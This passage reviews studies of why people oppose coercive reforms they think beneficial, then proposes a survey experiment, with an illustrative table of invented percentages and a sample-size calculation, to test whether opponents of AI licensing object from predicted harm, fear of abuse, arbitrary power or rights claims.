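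Some people separate the question of whether a coercive proposal would do good from whether they would vote for it. Baron and Jurney (1993), in *Norms against voting for coerced reform*, asked 51 people, mostly students, about six coercive proposals, including compulsory flu vaccination and a tax that would double the price of petrol. In 13.6 percent of cases, people thought the proposal would improve matters but would not vote for it. The reverse happened in only 2.7 percent.

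In a second experiment, 30 people opposed compulsory vaccination even though they accepted that it would do more good than harm, and 90 percent of them said it would take away a choice people ought to have. In a third, 249 people explained in their own words why they opposed any proposal they thought would do more good than harm. Violated rights were a common reason for opposing most of the proposals, but nobody said people had a right to burn petrol.

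These objections are close to rights claims, because the participants were rejecting openly adopted rules, not an official's arbitrary decision. They also show that people can object to a law they believe would help, though this happened in only about one case in ten. The share might be lower for AI licensing, because a licence for frontier models would apply directly to a few companies, while a vaccination law affects everyone's body.

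### An experiment on AI licensing

A survey experiment could test the same thing for licensing. Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo* describes a similar method used by Tetlock, who asked opponents of markets in organs and adoption for their reasons and then modified the proposals.

Researchers would recruit people who oppose AI licensing and randomly assign each to read one of four versions of a story about a country that licensed its most capable AI models for ten years and then ended the scheme. They would tell participants that the country is fictional.

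Half the participants would read about a licensing office with a good record. It decided each of 400 applications within 30 days and refused six. Independent testers, including critics of licensing, confirmed that all six refused models gave real help with weapons. The testers found no favouritism, and research grew as fast as in similar countries without licences. The other half would read nothing about the office's record.

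Within each half, some participants would read that the office published its criteria and had to defend refusals in court. The rest would read that officials gave no reasons and nobody could appeal. Everyone would then say whether they would support the same scheme in their own country and how much delay, error and favouritism they would expect from it.

The table gives invented percentages of support for four simple cases, in which all the participants share one kind of objection.

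| Kind of objection | No record, no appeal | No record, with appeal | Good record, no appeal | Good record, with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted harm | 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Predicted abuse | 10 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Arbitrary power | 10 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Rights claim | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

People who fear slower research should respond to the officials' record and care little about appeals. Those who expect abuse should value appeals when they know nothing about the officials, but much less once they are convinced the officials behave well. People who object to arbitrary power should value appeals just as much after a good record. Neither a good record nor a right to appeal should satisfy people who think nobody should need permission to publish. Real results would be mixed, because participants would differ and many would hold several objections at once.

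If support stayed low in all four groups, researchers would need to check what participants expected. Those who now expected little harm but still opposed the scheme would probably be making a rights claim, though they might fear something the survey had not asked about. People in the wheat experiment worried about a slippery slope in 25 percent of cases. If participants still expected delays and favouritism, they would not have believed the record, and researchers could learn little about their principles from their opposition.

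Liu and Ditto's results suggest that people who think licensing is wrong might be the slowest to believe it works. Dropping everyone who disbelieved the record could therefore remove the people with the strongest principles. A better design would add a fifth group, who would read only an argument that nobody should hold such power, with nothing about its effects. If they predicted more delay and favouritism than people who had read no argument, the principle would be shaping their forecasts.

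Appeals cause another difficulty, because people may think they prevent future abuse even where the past record is good. Researchers could therefore also ask whether it was wrong to give the officials that power at all. The scheme has closed, so nobody can object that the officials might abuse the power later.

The order of questions also affects people's answers. Baron and Leshner found that people with protected values accepted risky actions 36 percent of the time if they rated the actions before stating their values, but 18 percent if they stated their values first. Researchers should therefore ask about support before principles.

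The most important comparison is whether appeals matter less once people know the record is good. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the effect of appeals, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each of the four groups would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (4 × 0.25) ÷ 0.10² = 784 people

That makes about 3,100 opponents of licensing, not counting the fifth group. A national polling firm could probably find that many, but few of them would have written to an agency or thought much about model weights. Researchers could invite signers of open letters to take part anonymously, which would reduce the pressure to sound loyal. Because people can state opposition in a survey without giving anything up, researchers could also give each participant $5 to keep or donate to a campaign against the scheme.

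Even a large survey would not show why a company opposes licensing, because its engineers, lawyers and sales staff may all have different reasons for wanting the company to sign the same letter.
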